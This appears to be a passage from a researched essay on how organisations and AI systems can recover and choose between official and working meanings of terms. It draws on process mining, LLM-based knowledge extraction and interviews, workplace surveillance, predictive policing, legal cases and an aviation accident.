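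Three of the eight tickets break the policy, but a manager who saw the score of 0.92 might think that agents nearly always follow it. The score is high because silent tickets also contain correct steps. In an example from *Evaluating Conformance Measures in Process Mining using Conformance Propositions (Extended version)* (2019), adding a case that breaks the model raises the fitness of a log from 0.833 to 0.846, because the new case has more correct steps for the same number of errors. The score also depends on how the analyst draws the model. *Mining Insights from Weakly-Structured Event Data* (2019) shows that adding a single step to the model can change the score, even if that step leaves no event in the log.

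When a case differs greatly from the model, the program inserts so many tokens that later wrong steps can use the extra ones and pass as correct. Newer methods, called *alignments*, avoid this by looking for the closest match between each case and the model, but Berti and van der Aalst note that these methods are slow on complex models and large logs.

The place where tokens go missing is more useful than the score for finding a working meaning. All three silent tickets lack a token at the customer's confirmation, which is where the desk's usage departs from its policy. The next step is to find what these tickets have in common. *Business Process Deviance Mining* (Nguyen, Dumas and colleagues, 2016) reviewed methods that search event logs for patterns that distinguish deviant cases from normal ones. Elaborate patterns did only slightly better than counting how often each activity occurred.

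At the desk, the most useful clue would probably be how long agents wait before closing a silent ticket. If agents on every shift closed nearly all silent tickets 72 to 80 hours after the last message, all year, the practice would pass the stability test for a working meaning. The log could also help with the correction test, since a colleague who thought a closure was wrong might reopen the ticket. The reliance test needs other traces, such as the planner's staffing spreadsheet or the past queries that OpenAI's and LinkedIn's data agents use.

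### Steps without reasons

If ticket closures cluster at 72 hours, the agents may have settled on that period themselves, a supervisor may have told them to use it, or someone may have set a timer in the software. The log could look the same in all three cases, and if a timer closed the tickets, the agents might disagree with every closure.

A gap in the log is also ambiguous, because skipping an activity and doing it without recording it leave the same gap, according to *A Ground Truth Approach for Assessing Process Mining Techniques* (2025). Analysts usually read a missing token as a skipped activity, as *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) explains. Some of the desk's silent customers may have confirmed the fix by telephone. Their tickets would meet the policy, but an analyst working only from the log would count them as departures from it.

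A log can also make a departure look like compliance. *Secure Conformance Checking using Token-based Replay and Homomorphic Encryption* (Rodríguez-Flores, García-Bañuelos and colleagues, 2026) describes the log as process behaviour captured by information systems. It therefore has the same weaknesses as other recorded values. If the desk's software required agents to tick "customer confirmed" before closing a ticket, and they ticked it for silent customers too, all eight tickets would have a fitness of 1. The nurses who scanned a copy of a patient's barcode on a doorjamb would also have left a log that fitted the procedure.

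Managers who act on traces without knowing the reasons behind them can make the work worse. Bussewitz (2026), in *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways*, reports that managers at a medical clinic tracked the number and length of pharmacist Lannie Duong's appointments and told Duong to spend less time with patients. Duong often brought in interpreters for patients who spoke little English, which presumably made those appointments longer, but the length of an appointment alone does not show why it ran long.

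### Guidance that a model writes from experts' replies

Messages and conversations contain more of the circumstances of a decision than a list of steps does. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could use tutoring conversations to write down what experts know but find hard to put into words. In each conversation, a child in first to fifth grade makes a math mistake and a novice tutor replies. The novice's reply is paired with the one an expert would have given instead.

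The researchers gave GPT-4o 320 of these conversations and asked it to extract the experts' thinking process. For comparison, they used guidance from an earlier project that had interviewed four expert tutors. That project condensed the tutors' answers into three steps: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it. The researchers then recruited people who had never tutored mathematics, divided them into five groups and asked each person to reply to five mistakes. GPT-4o rated how useful and how caring each reply was, from 0 to 10. The gap in the table is the expert's average score minus the novice's for the same conversations.

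| Guidance that the novices received | Novices | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.84 |
| Written by GPT-4o without any conversations | 85 | 0.48 |
| Written by GPT-4o from conversations, in exactly three steps | 94 | 0.46 |
| Stated by experts in interviews | 87 | 0.43 |
| Written by GPT-4o from conversations, with no set number of steps | 91 | −0.09 |

Guidance from the conversations, in whatever form the model chose, left a gap 0.52 points smaller than the experts' own guidance did, a statistically significant difference. The 95% confidence interval for these novices' gap runs from −0.78 to 0.61, so the result does not show that they had caught up with the experts.

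The model's guidance improved the tone of replies. The gap in caring was 0.82 points smaller than with the experts' guidance, but usefulness did not differ significantly. One of the model's eight steps told tutors to begin by acknowledging the student's effort, and about 60% of the replies in that group opened with a phrase such as "Good try". The experts' guidance also mentioned encouragement, but as one item in a long list of possible strategies, so a clearer layout might have been enough to make novices use it.

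Another experiment makes this explanation more likely. GPT-4o wrote the replies itself, sometimes with general tips on correcting students from a college's and a university's websites. Overall, these replies scored about as well as those based on the conversations. They were less useful but at least as caring. The conversations seem to have contributed some knowledge of how to teach mathematics, but a developer could have got the caring tone from a public website.

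The same model wrote the guidance and rated the replies, so it might have favoured replies that followed its own advice. To check this, Cho and colleagues had eight experienced tutors rate 40 replies. The tutors' rankings correlated with the model's at 0.71 overall, 0.79 for caring and 0.54 for usefulness. They also tried Grok 4 Fast, a model from another company, as the rater, and it produced a similar pattern of scores. These checks make it unlikely that the main result is an artefact of the rater, but the lower correlation for usefulness means the study could have missed a real difference in usefulness.

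The ratings do not measure how accurately the guidance describes the experts. When GPT-4o followed the guidance it had drawn from the conversations, its replies scored 0.68 points higher than the experts' own. That is good for a tutoring service, but an accurate description of the experts' practice should lead to replies like theirs, including the abrupt ones. Similarly, if a model wrote a rule for "resolved" from the desk's tickets, and the rule led to better decisions than the agents make, it would not correctly describe what the agents mean by the word.

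Tutoring resembles a team's use of a term in that people apply a skill consistently without writing down a rule, but it is an easier case in other ways. The experts saw the same few lines of conversation as the model and had no reason to write anything but the reply they thought best. By contrast, a German GP who enters "back pain" may be thinking of the patient's insurance, and that reason may be recorded only in a private file or not at all. An outsider can also judge whether a reply to a child is kind, while only the team can judge whether a ticket counts as resolved in its own sense.

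A company could still try the method on its tickets and test the result differently. It could have a model write a rule from half of the tickets, apply it to the other half, and show agents the tickets where the rule and the record disagree. If agents defended the record, their reasons would show what the rule was missing. The company would need enough examples, because guidance from only one to three conversations gave unstable results in the tutoring study. It would also need a capable model. When the researchers repeated the experiment on written replies with Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, guidance from the conversations brought no significant improvement over no guidance.

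### Agents that interview staff

A company with few useful traces can ask its employees, and a language model can conduct the interviews. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent that questions staff about a database table to write a description of it. The agent starts with employees at the bottom of the hierarchy. After each answer, it updates its description, rates the description from 0 to 10, lists what is missing, and decides whether to continue with the same person or move to someone else. If an employee names a colleague who may know more, the agent goes to that colleague next.

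The researchers report a success rate of 94.9% across 864 simulations of companies with 20, 75 or 200 staff, in which a language model also played the employees. One employee in each company knew everything about the table, and facts about its columns spread to others much as a disease spreads through a population. In the largest companies, the agent reached that employee in only 14% of runs, so it usually pieced its description together from people who each knew a part.

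A run succeeded if its final description mentioned every column of the table, and 820 runs did. But the agent had the column names from the start, so it could succeed without learning what any of them meant. Other measures compared the agent's column descriptions with the originals. On a scale of 1 to 5, a language model gave the agent's descriptions an average of 4.37 for faithfulness and 2.65 for coherence. When the agent could see the original description, it lowered its rating of its own work from 7.43 to 6.75. These scores suggest that the agent recovered a good deal of the content, but much less reliably than the 94.9% success rate implies.

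The simulation also left out two things that make working meanings hard to recover. Every table had one correct description, so no two employees used a column in different senses, and the simulated employees had no reason to hide habits that broke the rules. Zuin and colleagues have begun using the agent with real staff at the Brazilian company Kunumi. They mention better documentation as a preliminary result but give no figures.

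Interviewing real people on a large scale is feasible. In *Evidence-Traceable Dynamic Interviewer Architecture for Expertise-Adaptive Qualitative Interviews Using Local LLMs* (2026), a language model completed 246 interviews about how employees use such models at work, adapting its questions to how much each person knew. The study evaluated the questions and the participants' experience of the interview, but did not compare the answers with what people did at work.

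*What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026) made a similar comparison and found that the interviews helped little. A language model interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each. The participants then answered 25 questions about dilemmas, and GPT-5 tried to predict their answers. It was right 40.0% of the time with the full transcript and 39.2% with no information about the person. Guessing the most common answer among the other participants was right 40.7% of the time. For 85% of the wrong predictions that the researchers audited, nothing in the transcript would have distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives.

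The interviews covered general psychological topics, so participants never got to explain how they would decide these particular dilemmas. An employee asked directly about "resolved" would surely say something more relevant. The study does show that follow-up questions cannot make up for interviewing people about the wrong topic. Among the 26 participants who answered both kinds, predictions were right 40.2% of the time with follow-ups adapted to the person and 39.4% with fixed ones. To learn what "resolved" means, an interviewer would do better to bring a dozen real tickets, including some silent ones from the event log, and ask the agent how they would mark each and why.

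### Asking for a case where the rule failed

Li and Zhao propose a more structured way to question people, which they call O-I-B-A-R, after its stages OPEN, IS, BUT, ACTION and RESULT. Its main idea is to pair a rule with a real case in which the rule failed, and then work out what was different about that case. A constructed example from the support desk might go as follows:

1. **OPEN** states a judgement that could be wrong and where it applies. An agent says that a ticket is resolved if the customer has been silent for 72 hours after a fix.
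2. **IS** gives a condition under which the judgement holds. It works for customers who could not log in, because they try again at once and write back if they still can't.
3. **BUT** describes a case in which it failed. A customer reported a fault in a monthly payroll report. An agent sent a fix on the 3rd, heard nothing and closed the ticket on the 6th. The report failed again on the 30th.
4. The agent compares the cases. Customers who could not log in had tried the fix within 72 hours, and the payroll customer had not. This gives the desk a question to ask about any silent ticket: has the customer tried the fix yet? Li and Zhao call such a question a *suspension* for as long as its answer is unknown.
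5. **ACTION** means finding the answer and acting on it. The agent checks the usage records, closes the ticket if the customer has used the feature, and otherwise leaves it open.
6. **RESULT** records what happened. If the fault often returns after one successful use, the desk may decide to wait for two. If a customer used the feature, found it still broken and complained to a sales representative instead, the desk has discovered another factor to check.

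The failure has to be a concrete event. "It may not work for other tickets" only restates the rule's limits without identifying what to check. If the cases differ in several ways, Li and Zhao recommend looking for further pairs that separate those differences.

They designed the method to fill four gaps in what organisations give their AI systems:

| Gap | What the system lacks | Example from the desk |
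|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Where the written rule stops working | Silence means little before the customer has tried the fix |
| Runtime value | A fact about the present case | Whether this customer has tried it |
| Responsibility | Who must find or judge that fact | Whether software checks the usage records or an agent telephones the customer |
| Learning | What a failure should change | Whether to wait longer or check something new |

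Li and Zhao propose O-I-B-A-R but present no test of whether it improves decisions. They accept that the method would be in doubt if different analysts drew different factors from the same incidents. It does have respected precedents. Psychologists have long asked experts to recall unusual incidents to find out which cues the experts noticed, and in 1970 the computer scientist Patrick Winston described a program that learned concepts from "near misses", examples that just fail to qualify.

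The method may also produce a rule that nobody follows. Experienced agents might already leave payroll tickets open until the end of the month, in which case the interview has uncovered part of the working meaning. Or the agent may have first thought of the usage check during the interview. The event log could help distinguish the two, since it would show whether payroll tickets stay open longer than others. People can also describe only the failures they noticed, so a customer who gave up and changed supplier may never become a BUT case.

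### What people are willing to put on record

Asking people about their work produces work-as-disclosed, which is what they are willing to say about it, and they have more reason to be careful when the listener keeps a permanent record. The Xerox technicians whom Orr studied told stories of difficult repairs to colleagues, outside the official documentation. Li and Zhao point out that their own method could turn such a story into a dated entry that identifies who made the mistake. Employees who expect an entry to count against them may leave out the failure or the details that would make the entry useful. They may also hold back when an AI agent interviews them and keeps the transcripts.

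A desk can mistake missing reports for success. Suppose each new case has the same chance, *q*, of revealing a factor that the desk has not yet considered. The probability that *T* cases in a row reveal nothing new is (1 − *q*)^*T*. After 100 such cases, the desk could be 95% confident that *q* is below about 3%, because a higher value would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The calculation assumes that the cases are independent, conditions stay the same and people report what goes wrong. If agents have stopped reporting failures, the desk will see the same run even if *q* is higher. Li and Zhao call this "silence-induced false stability".

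They raise several design questions, such as who may read the original accounts, whether the record needs to include anyone's name, and whether the organisation keeps the record separate from performance reviews. A desk could, for example, store only the question "has the customer tried the fix yet?" and discard the story of the payroll ticket. This would protect the agent who closed the ticket, but a colleague who later doubted the question could no longer check where it came from.

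### Recording employees to train AI

An employer can record people as they work instead of relying on what they choose to report. In April 2026 Meta told employees about its Model Capability Initiative, which recorded keystrokes and mouse movements to train AI models. According to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), the company explained that its models still lacked basic skills such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts. Employees could not opt out at first. They worried that the software would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some feared that the data would help build systems to replace them.

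Toohey (2026) reported in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* that by early June more than 1,500 people had signed a petition against the programme, and that Meta had begun to let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes or request an exemption. Later that month an engineer discovered that people across the company could access the data, which included private conversations. On 22 June, Washenko (2026) reported in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* that Meta was suspending the programme. The petition eventually passed 1,800 signatures. In September the programme was still suspended, and Meta said that participation would be optional if it returned. The company has not said whether it used the data to train any model.

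Meta's programme was meant to teach models how people operate computers, not what employees mean by their terms. Such recordings would be of limited use for learning those meanings. They would show an HR employee choosing "internal" from a menu, but not whom the employee expected to open the file. Someone would still have to ask, and employees who have just signed a petition may be unwilling to answer. Optional recording is fairer, but it could bias the data if the most experienced staff are the most likely to refuse.

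The data may also travel further than employees expect. Bussewitz describes an investigation in which three American universities found that some of the most common monitoring programs had shared workers' names, email addresses and other details with hundreds of outside companies without clearly disclosing it. Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, a nonprofit that helps workers organise, said that employers tend to try out more intrusive data collection on those with the least power in the labour market. A record of how a team works may therefore be easiest to obtain from the people least able to object.

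Encryption can solve part of the privacy problem. Rodríguez-Flores and colleagues developed a form of token replay that works on encrypted events, so one organisation can check its log against another's process model without revealing the log. They tested it on artificial data. The method could protect a company's records from an outside consultant, but it would not give employees any more privacy from their employer, which holds the original log.

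### Meanings that change after someone has captured them

If the desk's agents gradually move from 72 hours to 60, guidance that a model wrote from last year's tickets will still contain the 72-hour period, as will transcripts of last year's interviews.

Event logs are useful here because the analysis is easy to repeat. Each month, the desk could calculate how long agents wait before closing silent tickets. A steady fall from 72 hours to 60 would show roughly when the practice changed, but not whether the agents now consider 60 hours correct or were just busy that month. The desk could find out through a few short conversations with agents, which it would need only when the figure changed.

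A team can change how it uses a term without changing what the log shows. For example, agents might start phoning customers who have not replied by the third day, and close a ticket only if the customer says the problem is gone. If they did not record the calls, the log would still show tickets closing after about 72 hours without a confirmation, even though the agents' use of "resolved" would now be much closer to the official definition. The desk would learn of this only by asking its agents from time to time, even when the figures had not changed.

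## Which meaning should the system follow?

A support desk that knows what its agents mean by "resolved" still has to decide whether an AI system should use the word the same way. The system could follow the official definition, follow the agents' working meaning, or keep both and state which one it used. There are good arguments for all three, and the best choice depends largely on who relies on the answer and who is harmed if it is misleading.

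### The argument for the official definition

1. Someone with the authority to define the term adopted the official definition and has to answer for it.
2. People affected by a decision can read the definition and use it to challenge the decision.
3. A single definition lets people compare cases across teams and over time.
4. Working meanings usually lack these advantages.
5. A system whose answers affect people outside the team should therefore follow the official definition.

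One objection is that nobody takes real responsibility for many official definitions. Some of the hospital policies described earlier had passed their review dates, and others never defined their main term. But even a neglected policy usually has a named owner whom staff can ask to revise it. Nobody in particular adopted the support desk's 72-hour habit, so it is unclear who could end it.

Being able to read a definition also matters once there is a dispute, even though few people ever read one. Between April 2006 and September 2008, the British Home Office had a published policy that favoured releasing foreign prisoners who had served their sentences and were awaiting deportation. UKSC Blog's *Case Comment* explains that officials instead applied an unpublished policy that reversed this presumption, so detainees who cited the published policy were relying on a rule that officials were not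 using. The Supreme Court ruled by six to three that this was unlawful, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret foreign nationals detention policy was "serious abuse of power"* (2011).

The dissenting judges thought the detention was within the statute's purpose. UK Human Rights Blog's *Purpose, policy and publication* (2011) notes that, on that view, the difference between published and unpublished policies matters much less. The two men who won the case also received only £1 each. UK Constitutional Law Association's *Lumba v. Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2011) explains that this was because the Home Office could lawfully have detained them under the published policy as well. They were entitled to a decision made under that policy, but not to a different result.

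Records that use the same term are not always comparable. Doctors, for example, apply the same diagnosis codes inconsistently. An AI system can be more consistent because it can apply one definition to every case, but only if the records contain the facts the definition refers to.

### The argument for the working meaning

1. Organisations depend on practices that their written rules leave out.
2. These practices contain knowledge that the rules lack.
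3. A system that follows only the rules will therefore do the work worse than the staff do.
4. A system that does or supports the work should therefore follow the working meaning.

Industrial action provides some evidence that organisations depend on unwritten practices. In a *work-to-rule*, employees follow every rule and do only what their job descriptions require, and work slows or stops. The political scientist James C. Scott, in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), describes a long dispute at the equipment manufacturer Caterpillar. Workers went back from the faster methods they had developed themselves to the procedures the company's engineers had specified, knowing this would slow production and lower quality. Scott argues that formal order is always to some extent "parasitic on informal processes".

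But employees who want to cause disruption do not follow the rules as they normally would. *Secretary of State for Employment v ASLEF (No 2)*, a 1972 English Court of Appeal case, concerned a work-to-rule on the railways. Staff took some rules unreasonably literally, such as the duty to make sure an engine was in order, but ignored the rule that told them to make every effort to help the trains run and prevent avoidable delay. Following that rule could have prevented much of the disruption, so a system that gave it proper weight might have run the trains tolerably well.

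The court held that the work-to-rule was a breach of contract. Lord Denning, one of the judges, said that the rules must be read reasonably and according to "the way they have been applied in practice". On this approach, practice is part of the evidence for what an official rule means, so a system built from the text alone could get even the official meaning wrong. The approach supports a practice only if it is a reasonable reading of the rule, which the 72-hour habit is not. Denning also relied on the employees' intention to cause disruption. A program that read the rules just as literally would cause the same train delays without that intention.

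Some work-to-rule campaigns have little to do with literal reading. Johnson (2011), in *Do Strikes and Work-to-Rule Campaigns Change Elementary School Assessment Results?*, studied the test results of third and sixth graders in Ontario between 1998 and 2004. In more than 10% of schools, teachers held a campaign in which they stopped doing many of their normal activities, and these campaigns were associated with substantially worse results. This is evidence that the schools depended on customary work, but it doesn't show that reading a definition literally does harm.

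Scott's harbour pilot is a good example of knowledge that rules leave out. Near a major port, a ship's captain usually hands over to a local pilot, who knows the currents, sandbars and traffic there. Captains and insurers agree that this knowledge should override the general rules of navigation, although much of it would be useless in another port.

The objection to following local practice is that it contains mistakes and prejudices as well as knowledge. People notice a ship pilot's bad methods because ships run aground, but a team can continue a bad practice for much longer if the harm falls on someone else. If conventions last because they work for the group, as Herrmann argues, their survival isn't evidence that they work for customers, patients or the public.

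### What a model can learn from unlawful police practice

Predictive policing systems estimate where crimes will happen or who will be involved in them, mostly from past police records. *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) identified 13 American jurisdictions that had developed or used such systems while under government investigations or court-monitored agreements over corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal policing. In nine of them, data from the period of misconduct was available to the systems. Public information rarely showed whether the systems had used this data, so for most of these places the study shows only a risk that it affected predictions.

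The evidence is stronger for Chicago, where the police ranked people by their risk of involvement in a shooting. Most of the factors in the ranking came from arrest records. The ACLU of Illinois, a civil liberties group, had found that many of the city's street stops were unlawful and that police disproportionately stopped Black residents. The police gave risk scores to 56% of the city's Black men under 30. But more than a third of the people ranked had no arrests and had never been victims of a crime, so biased arrests cannot explain all the scores.

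Police can also understate the seriousness of crimes. The Los Angeles police misrecorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offences between 2005 and 2012. A model trained on those records would underestimate serious violence, although Richardson and colleagues found no evidence that the city's predictive system used them.

A system can then make the bias in its data worse. Suppose two areas have the same amount of crime, but earlier patrols recorded 11 crimes in one and 10 in the other. Each day the system sends the only available officer to the area with more recorded crimes, and the officer records one more there. After 100 days, the first area has 111 recorded crimes and the second still has 10. If residents also reported one crime a day in each area, the totals would be 211 and 110, which are proportionally closer but still misleading.

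In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign and Friedler (2017) used a mathematical model to prove why such loops occur. They found that residents' reports weaken the loop but cannot entirely remove it. They also showed that changing the system's inputs can prevent the loop and let the system learn the true crime rate.

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore to compare predictive systems with the older method of sending officers to areas with high recorded crime. Both methods produced feedback loops. The predictive systems were more accurate and less biased on average, but their bias grew faster, so they might do worse over a longer period. In some simulations, the bias sent more officers to White neighbourhoods.

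Semsar and colleagues also discuss a real trial by Brantingham and colleagues, which found no significant racial difference in arrests between days when an algorithm chose the patrol areas and days when human analysts did. This suggests that arrests were no more biased under the algorithm than under the analysts, but both could have been biased. The trial also did not examine how patrols change after long use of the algorithm.

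A system that follows the official definition of a crime still cannot apply it to crimes that nobody recorded. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) warns that arrests are not a good proxy for offending. Using victims' reports instead introduces a different bias. Semsar and colleagues describe a simulation based on Bogotá in which models predicted fewer crime hotspots in districts where victims reported less, whatever the actual crime rate. Police practice affects both which events enter the records and what officers call them, and a new definition can correct only the names.

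The argument for the working meaning therefore holds only if the practice is lawful and does not shift burdens onto people who have no say in it. The 72-hour habit may fail this test if many of the silent customers still have a problem.

### The argument for keeping both

1. The two meanings serve different purposes, such as auditing confirmed fixes and planning next week's staffing.
2. An organisation can store both values, and a system can state which one it used.
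3. People who know which meaning lies behind a figure can judge whether it suits their purpose.
4. The organisation should therefore keep both meanings as separate fields and have the system name the one it used.

Separate fields work well for reports, but an action usually has to follow one meaning. A help desk can report 500 confirmed fixes and 300 tickets closed after no reply, but it can't both close a ticket and leave it open. Someone must also decide which field controls each action.

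A second field also takes time to fill in, and staff who already enter dummy data to get past a compulsory field may do the same with another one. If software could detect customers' confirmations, agents would only have to record why they closed a ticket. Testing a model against both meanings also takes more work. Högberg and colleagues accept that building several ground truths does too, but argue that organisations should weigh the extra work against the consequences of overestimating a model's performance and adopting one that does not fit.

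People may also miss a note that explains which meaning a system used, particularly if they see only a figure copied into a presentation. Putting the meaning in the figure's label is safer. "Closed after 72 hours of silence: 300" is harder to misread than "Resolved: 800" with a footnote.

### Four hard cases

| Case | Official definition only | Working meaning only | Both fields |
|---|---|---|---|
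| A doctor softens a diagnosis code to spare a patient stigma | Exposes the patient | Misleads other doctors and researchers | Helps if the fields have different readers |
| An agent closes a ticket on silence | Counts finished work as open | Counts customers who gave up as satisfied | Works for reports |
| A crew habitually skips a safety check | Detects the omission | Treats the omission as normal | Helps investigators, but only the official rule can govern takeoff |
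| Officials narrow a legal entitlement | Applies the rule that the public can read | Repeats the unlawful decisions | Helps auditors, but only the public rule can govern decisions |

The diagnosis code is the hardest case. If an AI system read a doctor's private notes and replaced "back pain" with the psychiatric diagnosis that met the official criteria, the record would become more accurate, but the patient could lose the protection the doctor had tried to provide. Recording both in separate fields would help only if the insurer could not see the psychiatric diagnosis, which is roughly how the German GPs described earlier already work. Neither a developer nor a single practice has the authority to decide whether doctors may send insurers an inexact code. Until someone with that authority decides, the system should leave the doctor's code unchanged, and researchers should not use such codes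 to count mental disorders.

For silent tickets, the right meaning of "resolved" depends on the kind of business the desk belongs to. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how financial firms handle complaints. Its *DISP 1.5 Complaints resolved by close of the third business day* counts a complaint as resolved where the customer "has indicated acceptance" of the firm's response. The customer can accept verbally, but silence is not enough. Complaints resolved by the end of the third business day are exempt from the usual time limits, so a firm that closed complaints after three days of silence could wrongly treat them as exempt. The firm must also tell customers whose complaints it considers resolved that they may be able to go to an ombudsman. This rule does not apply to a software company's help desk, which can treat silence differently.

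The safety check shows how badly a stable practice can turn out. On 31 May 2014, a Gulfstream business jet ran off the end of a runway in Bedford, Massachusetts, and all seven people on board died. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff Gulfstream Aerospace Corporation G-IV, N121JM* that the pilots had not released a lock that holds the flight controls still while the plane is parked, and had skipped the check that would have revealed this. They had failed to complete the check before 98% of their previous 175 takeoffs. A model that learned normal behaviour from those flights would not have flagged the last one as unusual.

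The official account of the aircraft was wrong too. Gulfstream had designed a mechanism to limit the throttle levers to 6 degrees of travel while the lock was on, but tests on nine other aircraft found three to four times as much movement. A system that relied on the design would have wrongly predicted that the mechanism would warn the crew. The system would have been right to follow the official rule for the check here, but it would also have needed to measure whether the controls could move.

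Other crews skipped checks as well. In *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016), the US National Business Aviation Association (NBAA) analysed 143,756 flights from 2013 to 2015. Crews left out part or all of the check on 17.66% of them. The rate was 17.58% in the three months after the NTSB published its final report, so publicity about the accident had little lasting effect. These figures may not be typical, because only about 1% of business aircraft operators had a programme for monitoring flight data. The NTSB recommended that crews change how they use checklists, so that one pilot calls out each item and the other verifies it and responds. This is more promising than restating the rule, because it lets each pilot correct the other.

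The Home Office case is easier. A model trained on detention decisions from 2006 to 2008 would probably have learned the unpublished policy, and would have applied it more consistently than officials did. A separate record of how officials decided could have helped an auditor discover the problem, but it should not have guided new decisions. In a related case, *Regina (Kambadzi) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2011), the published policy required regular reviews of each detention. The Supreme Court held that the government had to comply with that policy, so routinely skipping reviews could not make them optional.

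### Who decides, and when an agent should ask

A team can reasonably decide what a term means if only its own members rely on it and nobody else is worse off as a result. When other teams rely on entries that use the term, someone responsible for all the teams has to decide, after hearing from the people who make the entries and the people who use them. That person can adopt the team's working meaning by changing the official definition, which opens the practice to challenge.

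Law and regulation take some choices away from the organisation. A British financial firm can't decide that silence means acceptance, and an airline can't let each crew decide whether the controls need checking. Managers can still add a field showing how often practice departs from the rule. They can also ask the regulator to change a bad rule, but they should not have a system quietly replace it.

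An AI agent should stop and ask when the two meanings lead to different actions, nobody with authority has chosen between them, and the action would be hard to undo or would affect people outside the team. It should ask whoever is responsible for the definition, who may not be the person who gave it the task. If the law has settled the meaning, the agent should follow that meaning and report the conflict, since a manager's permission would not make it lawful to use the other one.

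Where possible, an agent should ask about a kind of case rather than about each case. If the support desk's agent asked separately about each of the 300 silent tickets and each answer took two minutes, staff would spend ten hours replying. A single ruling on silent tickets would take a few minutes, and the agent could apply it until the policy or the practice changed. For a report, the agent need not ask, because it can give the figure for each meaning. The agent can do these things only if it knows that a second meaning exists, so the organisation has to record known differences in meaning before the agent starts work.

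### One definition for everyone or one for each team

An organisation can impose a master definition on all its teams, or let each team have an official definition for its own work only. A master definition makes totals comparable and gives outsiders one rule to learn, but it fits poorly in some places, as with the Canadian hospital's narrow "Previously Cancelled" status. Teams may also get around a definition that does not suit them, leaving the organisation with figures that only look comparable.

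A team's own definitions can fit its work better, but they make results harder to combine or compare across teams. Richardson and colleagues note that police departments often collect and classify data in ways that make it impossible to combine or compare. A team that writes its own definition can also choose one that makes its performance look better, and an AI system that serves several teams has to apply the right team's definition to each question.

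A shared definition can sometimes refer to local conditions. Scott describes advice, attributed by legend to Native Americans, to plant maize when oak leaves are the size of a squirrel's ear. This advice adjusts to the local spring. Scott contrasts it with an almanac that tells farmers to plant after a fixed date, which would be wrong for Vermont if it suited southern Connecticut.

NBAA used a similar approach to compare more than 30 types of aircraft. A check counted as complete if every control surface that the manufacturer required crews to check had moved fully in each direction. The analysts calculated how much movement counted as "full" for each surface, allowing for mechanical tolerances and the accuracy of the sensors. The support desk could likewise base an official definition on what it learned from its payroll ticket, and count a ticket as resolved once the customer has used the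 repaired feature successfully. The drawback is that the desk would need usage records for every feature it supports.
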